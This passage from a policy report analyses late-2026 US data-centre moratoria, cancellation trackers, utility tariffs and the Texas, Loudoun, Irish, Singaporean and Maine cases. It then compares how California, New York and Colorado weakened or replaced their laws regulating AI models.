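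Many restrictions are in places where little construction was planned. Maine had less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity when its legislature voted for a ban. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas, although more of the new data centres were going to rural areas. Some of the places with the most construction can't impose a moratorium. Virginia and Pennsylvania do not allow local moratoria, and West Virginia banned them for data centres in 2025. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world, had to take the slower route of requiring each new data centre to apply for a special exception.

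Other restrictions, such as New York's order, apply to a permit that the developer already has or doesn't need. In Indiana, a 2025 law prevents local governments from applying a new moratorium to applications they have already received. Bad drafting may also help developers, since 59% of the moratorium texts that Bommarito analysed do not define what they restrict.

Timing probably matters as much as either of these. It can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data centre (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*). A one-year pause that begins a week before a developer needs a building permit delays the project by a year, but the same pause causes no delay if it begins while the developer is waiting 18 months for a grid study.

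The October audit covers only moratoria, but critics can delay a project without one. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that Project Jupiter would not have power until 2029 because it lacked a gas pipeline, even though Oracle had told investors to expect the first deliveries to customers in early 2027. The pipeline company has since given a much earlier date, so their forecast may be too pessimistic. But at about 2.5 GW, Project Jupiter is bigger than the audit's three delayed projects combined, and its main obstacle was the refused pipeline route rather than a moratorium.

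### The cancelled billions

Trackers of cancelled projects report much larger losses. Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch, cited in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The first-quarter total was $130 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, yet its total for the year to early October exceeds the other two combined.

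There are also two different estimates of $64 billion. The older is Data Center Watch's total for projects blocked or delayed up to early 2025, which McGuireWoods was still repeating in August 2026. The newer comes from Relae, which also tracks cancellations, and covers only July to September 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects in those three months, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A summary of *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million. That must be a mistake, probably for $271 billion, since a single quarter came to $64 billion.

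These sums are hard to convert into computing capacity because some announcements seem to include the cost of the chips and others only the buildings. A campus proposed for Troup County, Georgia, would cost $9.7 billion for nearly 600 megawatts, or about $16 billion per gigawatt. Project Jupiter's developers have talked of spending up to $165 billion on 2.5 gigawatts, or up to $66 billion per gigawatt. At those rates, Relae's $64 billion could pay for 1 to 4 gigawatts, and Heatmap's $260 billion could pay for 4 to 16.

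The losses can be compared with all planned capacity or with the capacity expected to open. The broadest total comes from Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects. Its figures in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) imply about 390 GW of planned capacity in the United States. SemiAnalysis leaves out projects it thinks unlikely and expects 38 GW to open in 2027 and 62 GW in 2028.

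A forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate became the most widely repeated example of the problem. Sightline expected about 12 GW of data centre capacity to open in the United States in 2026 but found only 5 GW under construction. Bloomberg used these figures on 1 April in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, other outlets claimed that half of the year's data centres had been cancelled. Bloomberg's article was about equipment shortages, so it is not evidence about local bans.

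Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that much of the missing capacity had never been likely to open in 2026. One developer had announced a 5-GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due that year, but its website had little besides a contact button, and satellite images showed no sign of work. In Texas, companies had asked the grid operator to connect more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

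| Capacity affected | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 GW likely to be late (SemiAnalysis) | 21 GW in places with moratoria | 11% |
| 2.3 GW likely to be late (SemiAnalysis) | 38 GW due to open in 2027 | 6% |
| 2.3 GW likely to be late (SemiAnalysis) | 390 GW planned (Cleanview) | 0.6% |
| 16 GW cancelled (Heatmap, highest conversion) | 62 GW due to open in 2028 | 26% |
| 16 GW cancelled (Heatmap, highest conversion) | 390 GW planned (Cleanview) | 4% |
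| 7 GW not yet under construction (Sightline) | 12 GW expected in 2026 | 58% |

When a town refuses a campus that has no tenant, grid connection or equipment on order, a tracker of announcements records a cancellation, but SemiAnalysis records no change because it never expected the campus to open. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that opposition often stops rezoning proposals that exist only on paper but rarely slows a financed project that is under way.

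For data centres due in 2026 or 2027, SemiAnalysis's method is clearly better, since a project without equipment could not have opened in time anyway. But it may understate how much construction is lost in later years, because some of those paper projects, though nobody knows how many, would have found a tenant and become real data centres by 2029 or 2030.

Most of the firms producing these numbers also sell them. SemiAnalysis says its customers include the largest technology companies, energy and industrial firms and the biggest Wall Street investors. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, charges for its full quarterly report on political risk. Heatmap and Cleanview sell subscriptions to their data. Firms that sell warnings about local opposition gain when it looks dangerous. Many SemiAnalysis customers want the boom to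 continue, but they also pay the firm to spot delays before other investors do, which gives it a reason to be accurate. Bommarito gives his data away, though he has also written a guide for residents facing a data-centre proposal.

### Why 2028 is less certain than 2027

A new pause would come too late to stop most of the capacity due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW to open that year in the 20 leading states, and about three-quarters of it was under construction by November 2026. They expect 62.2 GW to open across the country in 2028, but construction on most of that had not started.

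That is why the elections of November 2026 mattered more for 2028. Voters in 13 states had at least 50 local measures on data centres to decide during the year. By 4 November they had decided 47 and chosen tighter control in 46, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). In Monterey Park, California, 88% voted for a permanent ban. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, future large projects can now get tax benefits only if local voters approve, according to Troutman (2026).

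The measures won 46 of 47 votes, but the places that voted were not a random sample. A measure usually gets onto the ballot because residents have organized against a data centre or because local officials expect the measure to be popular. Places where most people wanted the jobs and tax revenue probably held no vote.

The races for governor affect far more capacity. Thomas counts nine states with a governor or governor-elect who has promised a pause or already imposed one. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned data centres, or 41% of the national total, and more than half of that 158.6 GW is in Texas. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new construction, and Democrats also won a majority on the commission that sets the terms on which the state's main utility serves data centres. In Ohio, Amy Acton wants a pause until developers agree to use union labour, pay all their utility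 costs and bring their own energy. Another 18% of planned capacity is in states where the winning candidates want to change tax breaks or other rules without a pause.

The 41% measures how much capacity a pause might affect and is not a forecast of cancellations. Thomas stresses that the winners promised pauses and new rules rather than bans, and he expects the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide to be less exposed. The 390 GW of planned capacity is also more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028, so most of it will not open that year regardless of who is governor.

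Before the election, Barkin and colleagues made a narrower estimate of what would happen if a candidate who favoured a pause won in every state where one was running. Those states had about 30 GW of the capacity due in 2028. In the extreme case where all 30 GW slipped into 2029, about 32 GW would still open in 2028, compared with the 38 GW expected in 2027, so the buildout would stop accelerating for a year. The actual loss should be much smaller, because many projects will already have the permits they need and some pauses will end quickly.

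### What happened after the vote

The new governors do not take office until January 2027, so local councils have taken most of the action since the election. On 9 November the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027. A day later Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium with immediate effect, although it had no applications for the "mega data centers" it was pausing. Greenwood also reports that Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, were still working on permanent rules. Memphis had passed a 135-day pause in October by seven votes to five, after a tied vote on an 18-month one. Marshalltown's council argued about zoning for more than three hours and then sent part of the proposal back to its planning commission.

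None of this had visibly slowed the industry by December. Morales (2026), in *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028 despite bans*, reports that American capacity would nearly triple if sites at risk of delay also opened. The capacity at risk is therefore nearly as large as everything running today. Morales also cites the Dodge Momentum Index, which tracks building projects as they enter planning and was nearly 26% higher than a year earlier, mostly because of data centres. Developers were evidently still starting projects faster than critics were stopping them.

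### Stopped, delayed, moved or built on new terms

Relae's 11 refusals and zoning bans come closest to a list of projects that critics have stopped, though some of those projects may return through a new application or a lawsuit. The five withdrawals are harder to classify, because the developers may build elsewhere. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer withdrew its request to rezone land for a $1 billion campus backed by Meta after the township adopted a six-month moratorium.

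Nobody publishes a national count of projects that moved, which is a serious gap. If most blocked developers build in the next county, the billions in the cancellation totals mostly represent projects that were relocated. The growth of rural sites is consistent with that explanation, but cheap land would attract developers to the countryside even without bans in the cities. Data Center Watch notes that many governments now adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Some companies may avoid those places entirely, and trackers can't count the projects they would have proposed.

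Critics have had a clearer effect on the conditions for building data centres than on how much gets built. The order Governor Shapiro signed in Pennsylvania requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and get local government consent before they can receive state permits. McGuireWoods also lists new laws to protect electricity customers in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey. Heatmap reports that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker said he would pause tax breaks for data centres and asked the legislature for rules on their water use, energy use and secrecy agreements.

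A common grievance is that developers ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning which company is coming until late in the process. Jackson and Bernard write that in May 2026 Cuyahoga County, Ohio, warned its towns to watch for permit applications with vague descriptions such as "light industrial". Barkin and colleagues say Amazon Web Services and Google have started to drop the agreements.

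Some developers now also offer credits on household electricity bills. Barkin and colleagues describe how AirTrunk offered A$37 million to the community when it proposed a A$3.7 billion data centre in New South Wales, Australia. The offer is 1% of the data centre's cost, which may be a bargain for the company if it avoids a year's delay. Such offers can reduce political opposition. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a poll in which support for statewide moratoria softened if companies promised to pay for the electricity costs they caused and reduce damage to the local environment.

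Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions on projects than about pauses, because a developer can meet a condition by paying for a grid upgrade or changing its cooling system, and then build. They also think companies would have had to pay for the infrastructure they need even without pressure from critics, so critics can't take credit for all of that spending.

### How AEP Ohio priced its queue

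Special electricity tariffs are probably the most effective of the new conditions. A tariff is the prices and rules under which a utility serves a class of customers. Ohio already has one for data centres, and several other states are considering one, including Pennsylvania, where a bill would create a separate class for data centres using 25 megawatts or more (S&P Global, 2026).

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus and much of the state, stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry the extra load. Developers' requests kept coming and eventually reached about 30 GW. The utility could not tell which requests were serious, and if it built new lines for a data centre that never opened, its other customers would have to pay for them.

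In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a tariff that put most of this risk on the developers. A new data centre above 25 megawatts has to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full use. The developer also has to prove that it can afford the commitment, and has to pay an exit fee if it cancels. Large technology companies had argued for weaker terms.

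Suppose a company reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40, and the utility charges $10 a month per kilowatt. If it were billed only for what it used, it would pay $400,000 a month. Under the tariff it pays for 85 megawatts, or $850,000 a month. That is an extra $5.4 million a year that other customers no longer have to cover. The tariff would cost a developer even more if it reserved 100 megawatts at each of three sites but planned to build at only one. It would have to pay for at least 255 megawatts, so it has a strong reason to drop two of the requests before signing.

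After the commission's decision, AEP Ohio's queue shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. In a tracker of announcements, this could appear as a loss of 17 GW, more than seven times the delayed capacity in SemiAnalysis's October audit. Yet the tariff also ended the utility's moratorium, so developers who accepted the terms could be connected again. It probably led to more construction in central Ohio than a continued pause would have, while removing requests that nobody was willing to pay for. Speculative requests also slowed in Texas when the state began to require proof that applicants controlled their sites and a study fee of at least $100,000, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

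The tariff covers only the cost of delivering power over AEP Ohio's network. The price of the power itself depends on a regional market that the state commission does not control. If data centres in Ohio and neighbouring states use up the available supply, households can still pay more, even when every data centre pays its full share of delivery costs.

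## Do places that gain most from data centres restrict them less?

In 2026, places with more data centres mostly restricted them more, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing investment kept officials quiet. Texas, the largest American market for new data centres, froze permits for nearly two months. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres anywhere, stopped taking applications. In Maine, which has hardly any data centres, the governor vetoed a pause. However, this comparison is not a fair test of whether fear of losing investment influences officials, because the places with the most data centres also have the most people living next to them.

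### Texas

Thomas counts 88.4 GW of planned capacity in Texas, about 23% of the national total. Barkin and colleagues expect the state to add nearly 30% of the country's new capacity in 2028. Texas officials had courted this investment. In November 2025, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, welcomed Google's chief executive and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

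Abbott's Democratic opponent for governor, Gina Hinojosa, was the first to call for a halt. In July 2026 she proposed a ban on new approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect residents. On 3 August Abbott told the state's electricity regulator and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit the data centres waiting for a grid connection and to approve none until the audit was finished. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, power and water use, project ownership and plans to limit the effects on neighbours. The queue had grown to more than 1,800 projects, with 474 GW requested in total (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*).

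The audit was narrower than it sounded, covering only 250 to 300 projects, though these requested 200 GW in total (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT had already planned to check them, and Abbott's order moved the checks forward and added some requirements. Industry leaders praised the audit, while policy watchers doubted it would do much to curb growth (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout it*). Companies with serious projects had little reason to object, since removing speculative requests shortens the queue for them.

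Abbott's next order was harder on developers. On 21 September he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits to data-centre projects until the audits were complete. The commission regulates air pollution and rainwater runoff from building sites, so the freeze also affected developers who planned to avoid the grid by generating their own power. In October two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the commission was still issuing some construction permits. It suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

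By then, seeming to favour data centres was a liability for any candidate. In a University of Texas poll in August, 57% of registered voters opposed building one in their community and 30% supported it. Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new permits until new laws were in place. She wanted developers to hire union labour, give up non-disclosure agreements and prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water. She would also end subsidies and give residents a say in whether a data centre was built.

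On 3 November Hinojosa won with 56% of the vote. Radcliffe (2026), in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, notes that Abbott had led by six or seven points in summer polls and had begun the year with $105 million to her $3 million or $4 million. Elon Musk, whose AI company was considering new data centres in Texas, spent $224 million supporting Republicans there, according to figures Bickerton cites. Instrumental power conspicuously failed here. The result doesn't show that data centres decided the race, because Democrats did well across the country. Radcliffe quotes a Dallas political scientist who thought Abbott's main problem was being a visible Republican.

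Ten days after the election, Abbott's office told the environmental commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. The commission resumed reviewing permits, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects but had not published its findings. As of 5 December 2026, its report was due on 10 December, and regulators planned to discuss it a week later. The separate pause on grid connections, which depended on the audit, apparently remained in force.

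Abbott seems to have feared voters more than developers. He tightened the rules as the election approached and relaxed them after it. In September he had also said that developers must complete a state audit of their water use before getting permits, but the November announcement didn't mention the audit. Any threats by companies to leave Texas did not prevent the freeze. But the freeze lasted less than eight weeks, and Barkin and colleagues had thought some projects could absorb even one lasting until December. A governor might accept a short freeze before an election but still refuse a long one.

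### What Hinojosa can do with a divided legislature

Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, and the legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May. Downey (2026) reported in *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* that Democrats were on course to control the House by 83 seats to 67. Republicans kept the Senate by 19 to 12, so a bill needs at least four Republican votes there. Vikki Goodwin, a Democrat, will preside over the Senate as lieutenant governor, a post that normally has great influence over which bills reach a vote, but Downey expects the Republican majority to consider new rules limiting her powers.

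A pause may be easier to get than a law, since Abbott imposed his by letter. If Hinojosa can do the same, Republican senators who want construction to resume will have a reason to bargain with her. But Abbott appointed the commissioners who run the environmental and electricity agencies to fixed terms, so they may follow her instructions less readily than they followed his.

If Hinojosa restores the freeze in January and lifts it at the end of the session, it will last between four and five months. If she keeps it until new laws take effect in late summer, it will last seven or eight. Developers have about two months before she takes office in which the state is reviewing permits, and her promise of a moratorium gives them a strong reason to hurry.

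### Loudoun County

Few local governments depend as heavily on one industry as Loudoun County, outside Washington, does on data centres. The county has more than 250 of them, and Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that they provided 31% of its revenue. In 2026 the centres were expected to produce $1.3 billion in tax for the county (Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), or nearly $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents.

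The county has tightened its rules anyway. It ended automatic approval of new data centres in March 2025. By July 2026 it was considering a pause on all new applications, according to WTOP News' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes on data center development* (2026). Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports that the board voted for a pause in September and approved a ten-month pause on 17 November. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, gives the length as 12 months and adds that the vote also covered electrical substations. Both lengths would be right if Cornfield counts from the September vote. The pause may be challenged in court, because Virginia does not generally allow local moratoria.

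Opponents also had some success against individual projects. In October Amazon dropped its plans for data centres on a former university campus in Ashburn, which residents and elected officials had opposed (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus in Ashburn*). The board was more cautious about projects that its older rules still protected. On 1 September it delayed a vote on a proposal that would have stopped 23 such projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal that would have halted 23 data center projects*).

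A pause on applications costs Loudoun very little at first. Existing data centres keep paying tax, and new ones take years to open, so most of the revenue loss would come long after the vote. Voters will judge the board much sooner. Ten months from November 2026 is September 2027, two months before the next county election.

Loudoun's revenue also depends on companies replacing the equipment in its existing data centres, because much of it comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value every year. Companies can keep doing this even if the county blocks new data centres. By contrast, a county that depends on construction wages would lose income almost at once if building paused.

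Heavy dependence on an industry can even be a reason to restrict it. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that Loudoun already faced the prospect of data centres bringing in less money. A board in that position might reasonably want to keep some of its remaining land for other uses.

Neighbouring Prince William County has also moved to restrict data centres. In July its supervisors unanimously rejected a change to the county plan that would have cleared the way for a data-centre site of nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026). In September they voted unanimously to end automatic approvals of data centres (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

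### Virginia kept its tax break

The state government was gentler. In June 2026 Virginia approved the country's first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use, but it kept a tax incentive worth about a billion dollars (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). This is the best American example here of a government protecting an industry it depends on.

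The incentive is an exemption from sales tax, which goes mostly to the state, whereas property tax goes to the county. Opponents told Sowers that the exemptions cost more than the property taxes bring in. Even if they are right, Loudoun still gains, because the rest of Virginia shares the cost. Yet Loudoun, the county with the most to gain from data centres, paused new ones, while the state kept giving up revenue to attract them. State legislators may have been thinking of construction jobs across Virginia, or of losing projects to other states with similar exemptions. Most of them also represent people who don't live near a data centre.

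### Ireland and Singapore

Ireland and Singapore reached the limits of their electricity supply earlier than most American states. Each restricted new data centres for several years and then allowed more on stricter terms.

Ireland depends heavily on foreign technology companies, and a few multinationals, mostly American, pay a large part of its corporation tax. Data centres used 14% of its metered electricity in 2021. That November, the energy regulator told the grid companies to judge each new application by whether the local network was short of capacity, whether the data centre could bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could use less power when supplies were tight. This amounted to a freeze around Dublin, where the grid operator did not expect to connect new data centres before 2028.

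Data centres that already had connection agreements kept growing, and by 2024 the industry used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity. In December 2025 the regulator set rules for connecting new ones. Each must provide generation or batteries, on site or nearby, that match the capacity it asks for and can supply the wider grid. Within six years, it must also cover at least 80% of its annual use with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland.

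Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. It lifted the pause in January 2022 and then made companies compete for a small amount of capacity. The first competition, in July 2022, offered 60 megawatts to operators whose data centres would use no more than 13 megawatts in total, including cooling, for every 10 used by their computers. A year later the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four winners. A second competition opened in December 2025 with at least 200 megawatts on offer. It lowered the limit to 12.5 megawatts for every 10 and required at least half the power to come from green sources.

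Companies accepted these terms because Singapore had their customers and good undersea cables. Others built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data-centre markets. Singapore therefore got its conditions on a small amount of construction and lost some of the rest to Johor.

Ireland and Singapore are imperfect tests of whether officials fear losing investment, because a failing grid would also deter other investors, including Ireland's drug makers and Singapore's chip factories. A government that depends on foreign companies in general may restrict data centres to keep its other investors.

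### Maine

Developers had planned hardly any data centres in Maine when its legislature voted in April 2026 to pause new ones above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, saying she would have accepted a pause that exempted a data centre planned for a closed paper mill in Jay.

Block's argument concerns investment that officials hope to attract as well as investment they already have. It may therefore explain why the state with least to lose declined to act, even though that looks like the reverse of what the theory predicts. A town that has lost its mill may want its first data centre much more than Loudoun wants another one. West Virginia's ban on local moratoria fits this explanation, since the state was trying to attract the industry.

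### The cases compared

| Place | Dependence on data centres | Restriction | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | About 23% of planned US capacity | Pause on grid approvals from 3 August 2026, and on environmental permits from 21 September | Permit reviews resumed in mid-November; the next governor promises a longer pause |
| Loudoun County | 31% of county revenue in the 2024 audit | No automatic approval since 2025; ten-month pause on applications from November 2026 | Existing data centres go on operating and paying tax |
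| Virginia (state) | Most operating data centres of any state | New tax on data centres' electricity | Sales-tax exemption continues |
| Ireland | 22% of metered electricity in 2024; heavy reliance on technology companies | Near-freeze around Dublin from 2021 | New connections possible, with matching generation and 80% renewables |
| Singapore | About 7% of electricity in 2020 | Pause from 2019 to January 2022 | Small competitions with efficiency and green-power rules |
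| Maine | Almost none | Legislature passed a pause in April 2026 | Governor vetoed it |

Oregon, where Amazon, Google and Meta all have large campuses, is among the stricter places. On 9 October 2026 it widened an earlier freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water-discharge permits, until 1 July 2027, according to Barkin and colleagues.

These cases rule out the simplest form of the argument, that governments dependent on data centres won't risk restricting them. They can't show that dependence has no effect, because pauses are more likely to make the news than a dependent county's approvals, so any list like this one will include too many governments that acted.

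### Why the comparison can mislead

Data centres bring tax revenue, but also noise, power lines and competition for water. A county with fifty of them will get far more complaints than a county with none, and its officials may restrict the industry even though they depend on it. Without the revenue, they might have restricted it sooner or more severely.

An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 100 of 200 counties gain a lot from data centres, and their officials are less willing to impose restrictions than officials facing the same nuisance in the other 100.

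| | Counties that gain a lot | Share that restrict | Counties that gain little | Share that restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious nuisance | 80 | 50% | 20 | 70% |
| Little nuisance | 20 | 10% | 80 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 42% | 100 | 30% |

At each level of nuisance, the counties that gain a lot from data centres restrict them less. In the bottom row these counties restrict more, 42% against 30%, because most of them face a serious nuisance. Someone who saw only that row would conclude that dependence makes officials more willing to restrict data centres, when in this example it makes them less willing.

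The comparison could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because companies may avoid strict governments, as they may have done in the countries that Fagre and Wells studied. Dependent places would then look lenient even if dependence affected nobody's decisions. Texas, for example, had cheap land and light regulation long before it had plans for 88 GW. Nobody knows which error is larger.

### What a better study would compare

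A better study would compare places with the same nuisance but different revenue, such as neighbouring counties with a data centre near their shared border. Residents of both may hear the same cooling fans and see the same power lines, but only one county collects the property tax. If dependence on that revenue restrains officials, that county should be slower to impose a pause.

Tax agreements offer another way to test this. Some local governments collect the full property tax from a data centre, while others have given up most of it to attract the project. According to a headline in The Gilmer Mirror, Texas cities and counties have given up $1 billion in local taxes. A study could compare how two Texas counties with similar data centres and water supplies, only one of which had signed away its tax revenue, treated the next application.

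Bommarito's records are a good start on the governments that adopted a pause, but researchers would also need a matching list of the counties that considered one and rejected it. The study should measure restrictions by the capacity they delay, since a county that depends on data centres loses nothing from a pause that exempts every serious project. It should also separate the tax a county already collects from the tax it hopes to collect, because Loudoun and Maine suggest that officials may be more afraid of losing the tax they hope for.

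Changes over time would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. If a state took over a tax that its counties used to keep, the data centres and the noise would stay the same, but the counties would immediately depend less on data centres for revenue. Any officials who had held back because of that revenue should then start voting for restrictions.

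## What happened when legislators tried to regulate AI models?

American legislators have regulated AI models less strictly than the data centers that run them. By December 2026, California and New York had passed laws on the most powerful models, but these laws mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. The original bills would have banned the release of some models. Congress had considered several federal rules but passed none. Officials who weakened or rejected these rules seldom said they feared losing investment, although the people lobbying them often raised that concern.

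### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models and take steps to limit any risks they found (Fortune, 2024). They would also have needed a way to shut each model down and a yearly outside audit. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. For a serious violation, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation.

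OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. Opponents argued that it would discourage developers from investing in large models, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, said it would "kill California tech", and Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving would not help them, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based.

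Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Taken at face value, these are reasons to pass a different law, perhaps a broader one. But he also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He didn't mention lost investment, jobs or tax revenue.

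Newsom could have feared losing the AI industry without saying so in his veto message, so the omission proves little. Instrumental power, in this case lobbying, explains the veto at least as well. ABC News reports that many AI companies had spent the past year lobbying Newsom and the legislature alongside the California Chamber of Commerce. State Senator Wiener complained that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

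Newsom then asked a group of experts to suggest an alternative. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and had raised $230 million for her own AI start-up. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law's main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model (one of the largest and most capable). They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large developers resisted it much less than they had SB 1047.

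SB 53 requires a developer to keep the promises in its own published plan, but the developer can change the plan if it explains why, and the law sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. This could still affect a company that would otherwise quietly skip a test to meet a launch date, but it gives California no power to stop a release.

### New York's softened law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, went through a similar change in six months. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. In December she signed it on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law closely.

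| Bill | Could it forbid a release? | Largest penalty for a first violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Yes | 10% of the cost of the training computing | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | No | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York, June 2025) | Yes | $10 million | Hochul would not sign it unamended |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | $1 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

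The amended RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and it sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Hochul justified copying California by saying that the leading technology states should have a common standard while the federal government did nothing.

Seven months later, Hochul's pause on state permits for large data centres delayed an estimated 1 GW of construction, worth between $16 billion and $66 billion at the prices developers have quoted elsewhere. Her concession on the RAISE Act saved companies at most tens of millions of dollars in fines, plus whatever the freedom to release a risky model was worth to them. If she had mainly feared losing investment, she would probably have been tougher on models and easier on construction. Her choices fit Pepper Culpepper's theory better,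 because voters were following the fight over electricity bills and few were following the definition of critical harm.

### Colorado gives way

Colorado best supports the view that states retreat because they fear losing business. In 2024 it passed the first American law to put broad duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and the legislature later delayed its effective date until June 2026.

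Colorado's AI law never took effect. Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general, a Democrat, then joined xAI and the federal government in asking the court to suspend the deadlines. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Polis signed a replacement, which Holland & Knight (2026) describe as a substantial revision of the law's scope, duties and enforcement. The replacement takes effect in January 2027.

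The economic argument was prominent in Colorado. Many people in the industry had warned that the old law would make technology companies avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Polis said that replacing it would boost innovation in the state, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). A threat to avoid Colorado is more believable than a threat to avoid California, because Colorado has about six million people and most AI developers could manage without them.

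But Colorado faced a lawsuit, a hostile federal government and years of lobbying at the same time, and any one of these might have been enough. Polis could not run for governor again, so he did not have to worry about losing votes if jobs disappeared. The law also applied to ordinary employers and lenders that used AI, rather than targeting powerful models in particular. Many of these businesses had no compliance department, so complaints about the law's cost were more plausible from them than they would be from Google.

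### Congress and the states

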